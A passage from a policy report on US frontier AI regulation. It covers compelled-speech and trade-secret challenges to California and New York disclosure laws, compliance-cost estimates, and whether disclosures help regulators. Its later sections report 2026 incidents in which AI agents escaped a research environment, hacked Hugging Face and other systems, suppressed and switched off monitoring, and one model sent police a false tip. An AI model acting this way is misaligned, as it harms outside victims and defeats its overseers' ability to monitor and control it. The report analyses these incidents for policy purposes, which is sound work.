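Exempting small companies is harder to justify when the purpose is to keep dangerous models off the market, because a small company might build one. Some of the start-ups that Lyons wants to protect would meet the spending thresholds in ARI's plan and California's AB 1, and so would be covered. A voluntary scheme can favour incumbents too. Three of the largest developers saw the secret federal testing framework in draft, an advantage that spending thresholds do not address, and some makers of open models fear that they will lose customers because of the framework.

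### What officials might ask in return

A government that can delay a model's release can also ask its developer for favours, Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. If a developer can't earn anything from a model until officials approve it, those officials can attach conditions to their approval. At first they might ask for evidence that the model won't help anyone build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask the company to explain why its model's answers conflict with federal policy.

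Loesel cites China as a precedent. In 2022 it began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments and registration for generative AI services open to the public. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied that a model reflected the government's "core socialist values", which turned the registry into a licensing system. The comparison has limits, because an American company can challenge such demands before independent judges, but it shows that officials can expand a modest procedure without announcing a new policy.

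Loesel would rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, which needs no new law. But American officials can already put pressure on a developer without a licensing scheme. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

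A statute could therefore reduce political pressure if it set out the grounds for stopping a model and let a judge review the decision. Loesel's objection remains strong against any review with secret criteria and no appeal, even one that companies join voluntarily. It is much weaker against disclosure duties, because a developer that has filed its documents can release its model without anyone's permission.

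### Compelled speech

Disclosure faces a legal objection of its own. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and it covers companies. When a state makes a developer publish something, it is regulating the developer's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court may apply:

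- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test when the state dictates what someone says. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, is for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from 1985, is the easiest to pass. It allows the state to require commercial statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial, if they relate reasonably to a substantial interest and don't burden the speaker unduly.

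The leading AI case concerns AB 2013, a California law on training data that took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems open to Californians must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics, including where the datasets came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued three days before the law took effect.

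On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win (long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

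SB 53 may be harder to defend than AB 2013 because whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a judgment, while the source of a dataset is a fact. The Ninth Circuit has already blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children, partly because it required them to "opine on" those risks. Courts have also struck down mandatory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate, on the ground that scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts disagree at least as much about AI catastrophes. A judge may also hesitate to call a safety framework commercial speech when its main purpose is to protect strangers rather than inform buyers.

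A climate ruling on 9 November supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit allowed California to make large companies report their own greenhouse emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it held that requiring reports on climate-related financial risk, or on indirect emissions elsewhere in the supply chain, probably violated the First Amendment (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). An AI developer's summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment looks more like a climate-risk report than an emissions figure.

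SB 53's defenders still have good answers. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is stronger than its interest in informing shoppers or investors, and the act lets each company set its own danger thresholds instead of making it repeat the state's opinion. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, sides with California on AB 2013 in *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that two supporters of AB 2013 thought xAI would probably lose, but that a broad ruling for the company could also threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

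A Supreme Court win for drug makers in *PhRMA v. O'Day* could weaken the main justification for AI disclosure laws, which is the need to correct a gap in information. The drug makers are challenging an Oregon law that requires them to explain price increases. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law, partly because it corrects "information asymmetries" between drug makers and buyers. On 22 June the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views, and Morgan (2026) notes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75 percent of such cases. xAI warned in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has no limit, since buyers would like to know almost anything about a product.

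The compelled-speech objection therefore remains unresolved. A federal law such as the FRONTIER Act would not avoid it, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. Confidential filings and government tests are probably safer, since neither requires a company to speak to the public. If the courts limit publication requirements, legislators may turn to the more intrusive methods that the critics like least.

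### Trade secrets

Companies can also object that disclosure destroys their property. A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because competitors don't know it. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has recognised that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without paying for it. If a rule forces a company to publish a trade secret, the secret permanently loses its value. xAI argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources.

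Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks xAI's trade secrets claim is weak. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries, so xAI would have to explain why the same level of detail would ruin it. Courts also weigh the financial damage against the public purpose and ask whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy. xAI has a somewhat better argument here, because AB 2013 applies retroactively to models released since 2022, and a company can't undo a release to avoid the duty. Hattingh replies that AI was a new industry whose developers should have expected regulation.

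Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 and the RAISE Act make an exception for trade secrets, which answers most of the constitutional objection but makes the disclosures less useful. The developer initially decides what counts as a secret, and its most valuable methods may be the ones outsiders need to see to judge a risk. The FRONTIER Act would at least let federal officials see the full text, but the Commerce Department would then have to guard every large developer's secrets as securely as the companies do.

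## What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of frontier developers' compliance costs were made before any current state law took effect. They rest on little evidence and mainly count the staff time spent writing reports, which is a small expense for a large developer. Audits, help with outside tests and delayed releases could cost far more.

### The Commerce Department's 333 hours

The main official figure comes from *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in September 2024 to carry out President Biden's reporting order. The bureau never made the rule final, and President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

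Under the rule, a company would have emailed the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, had acquired a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and safety test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete any answer the bureau found incomplete, and seven days to clarify anything unclear.

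The bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, and that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's work. The bureau did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours or estimate the cost in dollars. It had also not published the questions companies would have to answer.

The average depends on how many companies share the total. If only five had been over the thresholds, the average would have been 1,000 hours. The lowest average that the bureau's figures allow is 333 hours, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) misread as the bureau's maximum for each company.

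Industry groups objected that even this reading understated the work. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) argued that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the time involved. SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, said its members' experience pointed to much more work, and worried about the burden on start-ups. The Chamber, which had surveyed its members, said a report would need input from the people who run the computing clusters, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, as well as from the lawyers who advise each group.

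None of the three groups gave its own estimate of the hours required. This is surprising because the bureau had already required companies to complete a survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so some of the groups' members probably knew how long it took. All three also wanted less frequent reports, which gave them a reason to stress the burden. The Chamber's point about coordination is still plausible, because getting several departments to agree on how to describe a secret training run can take longer than writing the description.

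Weak estimates of this kind are common in the US government. *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, examined 200 federal requests for information, the 50 largest at each of four agencies. Where officials had no data on how long a form took, they relied on their own judgement. For 76 of the requests, they did not convert the estimated hours into dollars, although the White House budget office requires it. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Officials had consulted the public beyond the usual published notices on 113 of the requests, but only six of those requests included evidence that the consultation covered the estimated hours.

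GAO did not include the Commerce Department in its sample, and it found both overestimates and underestimates. Its findings are a good reason to distrust the 333-hour figure, but they don't show that the true figure is higher.

### Asking chatbots instead

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, an article for AEI, Rinehart (2025) tried to get a better estimate from language models. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play a compliance officer at a company covered by the Commerce rule and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. ChatGPT's answer was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140.

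Rinehart also tried this on two Californian privacy rules, and concluded from all three exercises that officials systematically underestimate the work. The answers for the Commerce rule barely support that conclusion. One was below the official figure, another was 14 percent above it, and the highest was four times the lowest. Such wide disagreement suggests that the answers were guesses, as it would if they came from three human experts.

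The method itself is also doubtful. Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study in which Park and colleagues gave language models interviews with 1,052 real people, had the models imitate each person, and measured how closely the imitations matched the person's attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart describes no interviews with compliance officers and no records of real filings to compare with the answers. A chatbot can produce a detailed list of tasks and hours whether or not the hours are right. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and does not treat them as definitive. Claude's 1,140 hours is useful mainly as a high figure for testing how much the number of hours matters.

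### From hours to dollars

Someone who wants a cost in dollars has to choose a wage. Economists working for California used $100.61 an hour for lawyers when they estimated the cost of the state's privacy rules. At that wage, the official estimate and Claude's much higher one give these costs:

| | 333 hours | 1,140 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at $100.61 an hour | about $33,500 | about $115,000 |
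| Share of $500 million in revenue | 0.007 percent | 0.02 percent |
| Share of $10 million in revenue | 0.3 percent | 1.1 percent |

A different wage would change the amounts but not the conclusion for large companies. California's economists used a blended rate of $56.40 an hour for a mix of lawyers, compliance officers and office staff, which would reduce the cost of 333 hours to about $19,000. Rinehart found a market rate of $395 an hour for some software engineers, which would bring the cost of 1,140 hours to about $450,000. Frontier developers pay their best researchers much more than that, but even at $1,000 an hour, 1,140 hours would cost $1.14 million, or about 0.2 percent of $500 million.

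Rinehart also cites a guess by Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, that the Commerce rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. This is 17 to 24 times the cost of 333 hours in the table. Wan's company is not a frontier developer, and Rinehart gives no method for the range. Even the top of the range is less than 0.2 percent of $500 million.

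The bottom row of the table shows why critics think fixed costs protect incumbents. A company with a fiftieth of the revenue pays 50 times as large a share of its revenue for the same report.

However, revenue is a poor measure of size for a company that trains frontier models. A start-up might earn $10 million in a year and spend $100 million of its investors' money. The $115,000 would be about 0.1 percent of its spending and would be unlikely to decide whether it survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security made a similar point when it certified that its rule would not significantly affect small businesses, defined as those with at most $47 million in revenue. It said that every company over the rule's thresholds was a "well-resourced" technology company, because small businesses rarely have access to that much computing power.

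The bureau's defence gets weaker as computing gets cheaper, since a fixed threshold then covers smaller companies. The revenue thresholds in the state laws spare such companies the heavier duties. Industry groups have complained about both approaches. In 2024 SIIA worried that reporting would burden start-ups, and in 2025 CCIA and two other groups objected that SB 53's main duties left out small developers whose models might be dangerous.

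The number of companies a law covers matters even more for the total cost. The 5,000 hours a year that Commerce estimated for the whole industry would cost about $503,000 at $100.61 an hour. California's privacy rules require a risk assessment officially estimated to take 120 hours, but up to 52,326 businesses might have to do one, at a first-year cost of up to $354 million. Most of the billions of dollars that Rinehart warns AI legislation could cost would come from rules like these, which cover ordinary businesses, and almost none from duties on frontier developers.

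### What the newer laws' analyses counted

The Commerce estimate is only a rough guide to the cost of complying with current laws. The proposed rule covered computing clusters, which SB 53 does not, and lacked SB 53's requirements to publish documents and provide an internal channel for whistleblowers.

Legislators had better figures for the state's costs than for the companies'. The fiscal comments in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the final votes, cover only public bodies. By their estimate, the Office of Emergency Services will need perhaps the low millions of dollars a year to receive and review reports, plus money to set up the system. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands a year to advise on definitions, and the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff to enforce the act. If these figures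 and the Commerce estimate are both roughly right, California will spend more on handling the reports than the companies spend on producing them.

Late amendments made the act cheaper for developers. Legislators dropped the independent audits that would have been required from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis does not estimate how much any of these changes would save developers.

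It does quote developers and trade groups on the burden. Anthropic wrote in support that the act would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, the act adds little cost for a company that already publishes a safety framework and system cards, because it would pay for most of the work anyway. Anthropic wanted the bill to pass, so it had a reason to make compliance sound easy. It also argued that without the law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. For a company that would have cut back, the cost of the law includes the money it would have saved.

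The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another trade group, jointly opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called quarterly summaries of internal-use risk unnecessary and objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a "possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The extract reproduced in the analysis gives no figure for the cost of complying, but the threat of a fine raises that cost. A single maximum penalty is about 30 times the cost of 333 hours of a lawyer's time, so a cautious company will pay for extra checks that estimates of form-filling don't include.

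New York will also charge large developers for its oversight office, but the RAISE Act's section on registration, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets no amount. If the office cost $2 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $400,000, or about 12 times the official estimate for the Commerce paperwork.

Illinois legislators adopted the first state audit duty quickly. The bill reached the House on 21 May 2026 and passed six days later by 110 votes to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), which covers the bill's history up to 30 May, lists no fiscal note, a state agency's estimate of what a bill will cost. Such a note would have dealt mainly with the state's budget anyway.

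When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost companies €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. That estimate is of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs, because negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

### Repeating the work for each government

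A developer that sells its models widely must satisfy several governments at once. This should add little to the cost of preparing the main documents because, according to Morrison Foerster, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the laws in California, New York and Illinois have "effectively created a national compliance standard". OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, which suggests it didn't expect a third state's law to add much cost.

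Most of the repeated work is in the filings. From January 2027, a large developer will owe quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to three states, or 12 a year, although it can probably send much the same text to each. After a serious incident, it will have to work out which laws cover the event and when each report is due. The simplest policy is to file every report by the shortest deadline that any of the governments sets.

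Legislators can reduce this work by accepting reports made under each other's laws. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the state's new office accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. The developer must still send New York a copy. The provision covers only incident reports made under federal rules, so it excludes reports written for California, as well as frameworks and quarterly summaries.

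The paperwork burden depends heavily on whether jurisdictions accept similar documents. Suppose the first jurisdiction's paperwork takes 333 hours. If three others accept nearly the same documents and each adds 10 percent, the total is about 433 hours. If each has its own forms and the company must start again every time, the total is 1,332 hours, which is more than Claude's estimate for the Commerce rule. For this reason, SIIA asked in 2024 for coordination with the EU's Code of Practice.

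Each office that receives a confidential filing is another place it could be stolen from. The Commerce rule would have required companies to email their notices. SIIA objected that even an encrypted attachment is unsafe if the password arrives in the same inbox, and suggested a secure portal instead. The cost of a leak is hard to estimate, but one stolen description of a training method could be worth more to a competitor than a company spends on reports in a decade.

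### Auditors and outside testers

The Commerce rule would have required companies to report any test results they had, but not to run tests. Laws that require more scrutiny cost more, because someone has to carry it out and the developer's staff have to help.

In Illinois the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If five specialists each spent a year (2,000 hours) on such an audit at $148 an hour, the market rate Rinehart found for cybersecurity consultants, the fee would be $1.48 million. That is 44 times the cost of 333 hours of legal work, but only 0.3 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. For a company with $10 million in revenue it would be 15 percent, so a revenue threshold matters much more for audits than for reports. The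 actual fee could be far higher. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for one year's financial audit, and auditors who understand frontier models are scarce and could charge more than ordinary consultants.

Outside tests take up engineers' time even when the government pays the testers. Someone at the company has to set up secure access, remove safeguards, explain how the model uses tools, and check whether a strange result is a real finding or a software fault. If five engineers spent two weeks on this for each of six models a year, they would spend 2,400 hours, more than twice Claude's estimate for the Commerce paperwork. The company can't easily solve this by hiring, since the people who can help the testers are often the same people who look for dangers in the next model. When they are, helping with outside tests leaves them less time for the company's own testing.

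### Waiting to release a model

A short delay can cost more than all the paperwork. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to its developer's revenue, releasing it 30 days late would cost about $82 million in sales, more than 700 times the $115,000 in the table. Thirty days is the longest period for which a developer gives the government access under the June 2026 executive order. The developer would recover some of the lost sales if the model also stayed on sale for longer, but not if a rival's next release made it obsolete on the same date.

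A delay can also shorten a developer's lead. If the best closed models are about three months ahead of the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, a full 30-day delay would erase about a third of that lead. The federal testing framework leaves out open models, so their developers would not have to wait.

In practice the loss should usually be smaller. Developers already test a model for weeks before release, and a government review that runs at the same time may add only a few days. If every large American developer goes through the same review, none of them falls behind the others, although they all lose time to open models and foreign competitors. The trusted partners who get a model early can also use the delay to fix their software, so better security elsewhere offsets some of the developer's lost sales.

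Disclosure duties cause little delay, because no official has to approve the documents before a release. A company might still hold back a model until its lawyers finish the transparency report, but it controls how long that takes.

### The cost to taxpayers

Government testing shifts some of the expense from companies to the public. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about 160 times the Commerce estimate of the total paperwork cost.

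CAISI's record allows a rough estimate of what a test costs. By May 2026, about 21 months after signing its first agreements with developers, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. If it had received its present $10 million a year throughout and spent all of it on those evaluations, each would have cost about $440,000. The true average could be lower, because the centre also writes guidance and does research, or higher, because specialists from other agencies join the tests and their salaries don't appear in CAISI's budget.

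A legislature could make developers pay for the testing body, as New York does for its new office. If the five companies with CAISI agreements equally shared the cost of a body as large as AISI, each would pay about $16 million a year. That would be 0.03 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but more than 3 percent for one with $500 million, so a fair levy would probably have to rise with revenue.

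## Whether disclosures tell regulators what they need to know

A large developer can produce every document the state laws demand for a tiny share of its revenue, but the money is wasted unless officials learn something from the documents that they couldn't learn by using the model. Scholars at Stanford had doubts about this before any of the state laws existed. In late 2023, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examined four popular proposals for regulating AI, including disclosure, and asked whether they were feasible. Rishi Bommasani and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the essay, later helped write the California report that recommended transparency, so the essay is more useful as a list of what a disclosure law has to get right than as a case against having one.

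### Where disclosure goes wrong

A law can make a company disclose only what it knows or can find out. Guha and colleagues note that federal guidelines ask developers to outline a project's potential impacts in advance, but doubt that developers can tell which harms are likely or how serious those harms will be. The summaries of catastrophic risk required by SB 53 raise the same difficulty because they concern something that has never happened. One careful developer might put the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and another at one in a hundred thousand, and no existing test could show which estimate was more accurate. American securities law protects companies whose forecasts turn out to be wrong, and SB 53 excuses statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. These protections are fair to the companies, but they mean officials can't treat the summaries as measurements.

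Test results should be more useful than descriptions of how a company built its model. In 2022 Meta trained a model called Galactica on carefully chosen scientific papers, but it still produced false scientific claims. A regulator who had read only about the training data would have expected a more reliable model.

Officials also need a way to check the disclosures they receive. Supporters of AI disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels, but Guha and colleagues think the comparison points to a weakness in disclosure. Federal officials had cut back their random checks of nutrition labels, and in 1994 the GAO concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

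The federal government has struggled to describe even its own use of AI. About 30 Stanford students needed more than a year to list the AI systems that federal agencies used. A 2020 executive order then required the agencies to publish such lists themselves. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system because it did not count the system as AI. A company has stronger reasons than these agencies to choose a definition that lets it disclose less, because it has competitors and a product to sell.

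Disclosure can make matters worse. In several experiments, advisers who had to reveal a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice, and their clients felt awkward rejecting it because that would signal distrust. A developer that has published a warning might similarly feel it has done its duty. Paperwork for each new version of a model could also delay fixes to the old one. Guha and colleagues also worry about the burden on small firms, though the revenue thresholds in the state laws largely deal with that.

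Research on other industries gives mixed results. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that people rarely read what companies must tell them, often can't understand it and seldom use it. They argued that legislators keep adding such rules because the rules are cheap and few people object. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil were more hopeful. They found that disclosure works when people get the information as they make a decision, in a form that fits how they already decide, and when companies notice the reaction and change what they do.

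One of their best examples was Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade in the window since 1998. A well-known study credited the grades with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. In 2019 Daniel Ho, who also co-wrote the Stanford essay, and two colleagues repeated the analysis with better data, and the effect did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had pushed up the region's figures just before the grades began. The example is also a poor match for SB 53, because public inspectors award the restaurant grades, while AI developers write their own disclosures.

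Ben-Shahar and Schneider were thinking mainly of ordinary consumers, so their objection has less force for a state office that pays people to read its filings. Guha and colleagues cite research on hedge funds, whose investors are also sophisticated readers. When these funds had to disclose more, they changed their internal governance and reported more accurately, even without much enforcement. But a study of new accounting rules found the benefits mostly in places that tightened enforcement at the same time. Companies that sell shares also face analysts who examine their accounts closely and shareholders who can sue over a false statement. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue and doesn't require anyone to audit the filings.

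### How the published documents score

Outsiders have tried to measure how much the companies' documents contain. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They published the grades in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, when no American law yet required such frameworks.

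The graders used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who is responsible. The graders scored each company on every criterion, giving 780 scores in all, and explained each score with quotations from the company's framework. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

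The scores are so low partly because the benchmark is demanding. It draws on industries that had decades of accidents to learn from, and SaferAI's own staff helped to write it. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, and got 54 percent, three times the median. Each commitment behind that figure had already been made by at least one company, so it would be hard for a competitor to call any of them impossible.

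The details matter more to a regulator than the total scores. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without giving any measurable condition. Most wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured their risks against those of their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified dangers. Their measures against losing control of a model were mostly plans for research, and seven months later OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents.

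Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies' own staff than to outsiders who want to hold the companies to account. This is a serious problem for SB 53, whose main sanction applies to a developer that breaks its framework, because nobody can show a breach without knowing what the framework commits the developer to. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks should help.

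The graders looked for written commitments and did not judge how good they were or whether the company kept them, so a high score would not prove that a company was safe. A developer could score 100 percent and ignore its framework, or it could protect the public better than its documents suggest.

Two other gradings from the same month measure different things. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on how many of 100 items of information they disclose, on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 for the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, partly because of new companies and new questions. IBM, which does not build frontier models, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company could disclose every item and still have a dangerous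 model.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies' overall safety work for its AI Safety Index. The experts rely on public documents and the companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C+, and none of the eight companies got better than a D for its plans to control future systems that might threaten humanity. Because the evidence comes largely from the companies, the grades reward those that describe their work well.

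In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also became the first two large developers to disclose that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Either their better grades did not reflect better control of their models, or the two companies were more willing than others to admit failures, and the grades don't show which.

### SB 53's first year

Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires, but the public knows very little about the confidential filings. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. The yearly incident summaries, which go to the Legislature and the governor, start only in January 2027, so throughout the law's first year outsiders could not find out how many incidents, if any, developers had reported. If the first summary listed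 no incidents, it would be hard to tell whether nothing serious had happened or the law's definition of an incident was too narrow.

The published documents let outsiders look for broken promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, twice accused OpenAI of breaking its promises. In February 2026 it said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. According to Fortune (2026), the model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity. At that level the framework called for protection against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its narrower reading in the safety report published with the model.

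SaferAI's graders had described this problem two months earlier. A company that writes an unclear commitment can decide what it means after the model is ready. The Attorney General could ask a court to reject OpenAI's reading, but would have to argue about what the company meant in its own document.

The second accusation was simpler. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI had promised to publish certain risk assessments but had not done so for its new Astra models. One of the missing assessments concerned loss of control. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a promised document by looking for it, but they usually need access to the company's systems or a tip from its staff to check whether it has installed a safeguard.

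SB 53 makes such tips less likely than its supporters had hoped. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed the group of employees the law protects and weakened other safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer outside that group takes a larger risk by reporting that a published statement is false.

### What the 2026 incidents revealed

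The hack of Hugging Face in July is the best available check on these arguments, because people outside OpenAI have since investigated it. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

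OpenAI says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on 21 July and published a fuller account on 26 August. SB 53 did not require either step. Nobody had been hurt, and Pho reported that the state considered the hack below the law's threshold for an incident report.

Legislators could lower that threshold, as the FRONTIER Act would, but this would not have produced a much earlier warning. The reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident, and in this case the victim learned of it first. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and misusing other people's systems. Incident reporting depends on the developer's own monitoring, which was one of the things that failed here.

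Other cases became public more haphazardly. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents and cites press reports for them. Two reports from 23 September, two months after the Hugging Face announcement, concerned OpenAI agents that had tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and had got into an Australian government health database. An October report, based on information from officials, described a false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model had sent to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to act against the companies, so they have a reason to make the list look alarming. The list also does not establish who first noticed each event.

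A public body that runs the test itself can at least see the problem directly, as AISI did when models took unauthorised actions during its tests that July.

The most informative figures come from California's investigation of OpenAI, which the Attorney General's office subpoenaed on 30 September. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents, and an official who relied on the public count would have had a very incomplete picture. There may be innocent reasons for the gap, since OpenAI might have found some incidents after it published its count or judged some too trivial to publish. No court has yet tested the allegation.

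Investigators got the larger number through a legally enforceable request. They had reason to ask because another company knew it had been attacked. An incident that stays inside the developer's own network has no outside victim to notice it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and switched off monitoring. This looks closer to the one kind of incident that SB 53 covers before anyone is hurt, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Because the filings are secret, the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent the state a report.

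Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can also rest on breaches of other laws. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But the older laws also let the state ask a judge to change how the company operates and to take away its profits from the alleged violations.

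OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. It says it has been open about the hack and has published detailed technical reports as well as independent ones. But the complaint alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the company's violations because of its lack of transparency. SB 53, which Bonta's office enforces, had by then been in force for ten months. Other states also had to ask for information. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI after the hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

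### Whether the law needs a standard of its own

Some critics think that better reporting would not fix the main fault. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* objects that SB 53 never defines an adequate risk assessment and does not forbid developers from releasing models that fail the tests they chose. Legislators knew this when they considered the bill. The California Assembly committee that analysed an earlier draft wrote that the draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

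To support its objection, the article argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. Few supporters of disclosure would claim that it could solve such problems alone, and these examples don't show what would have happened without it.

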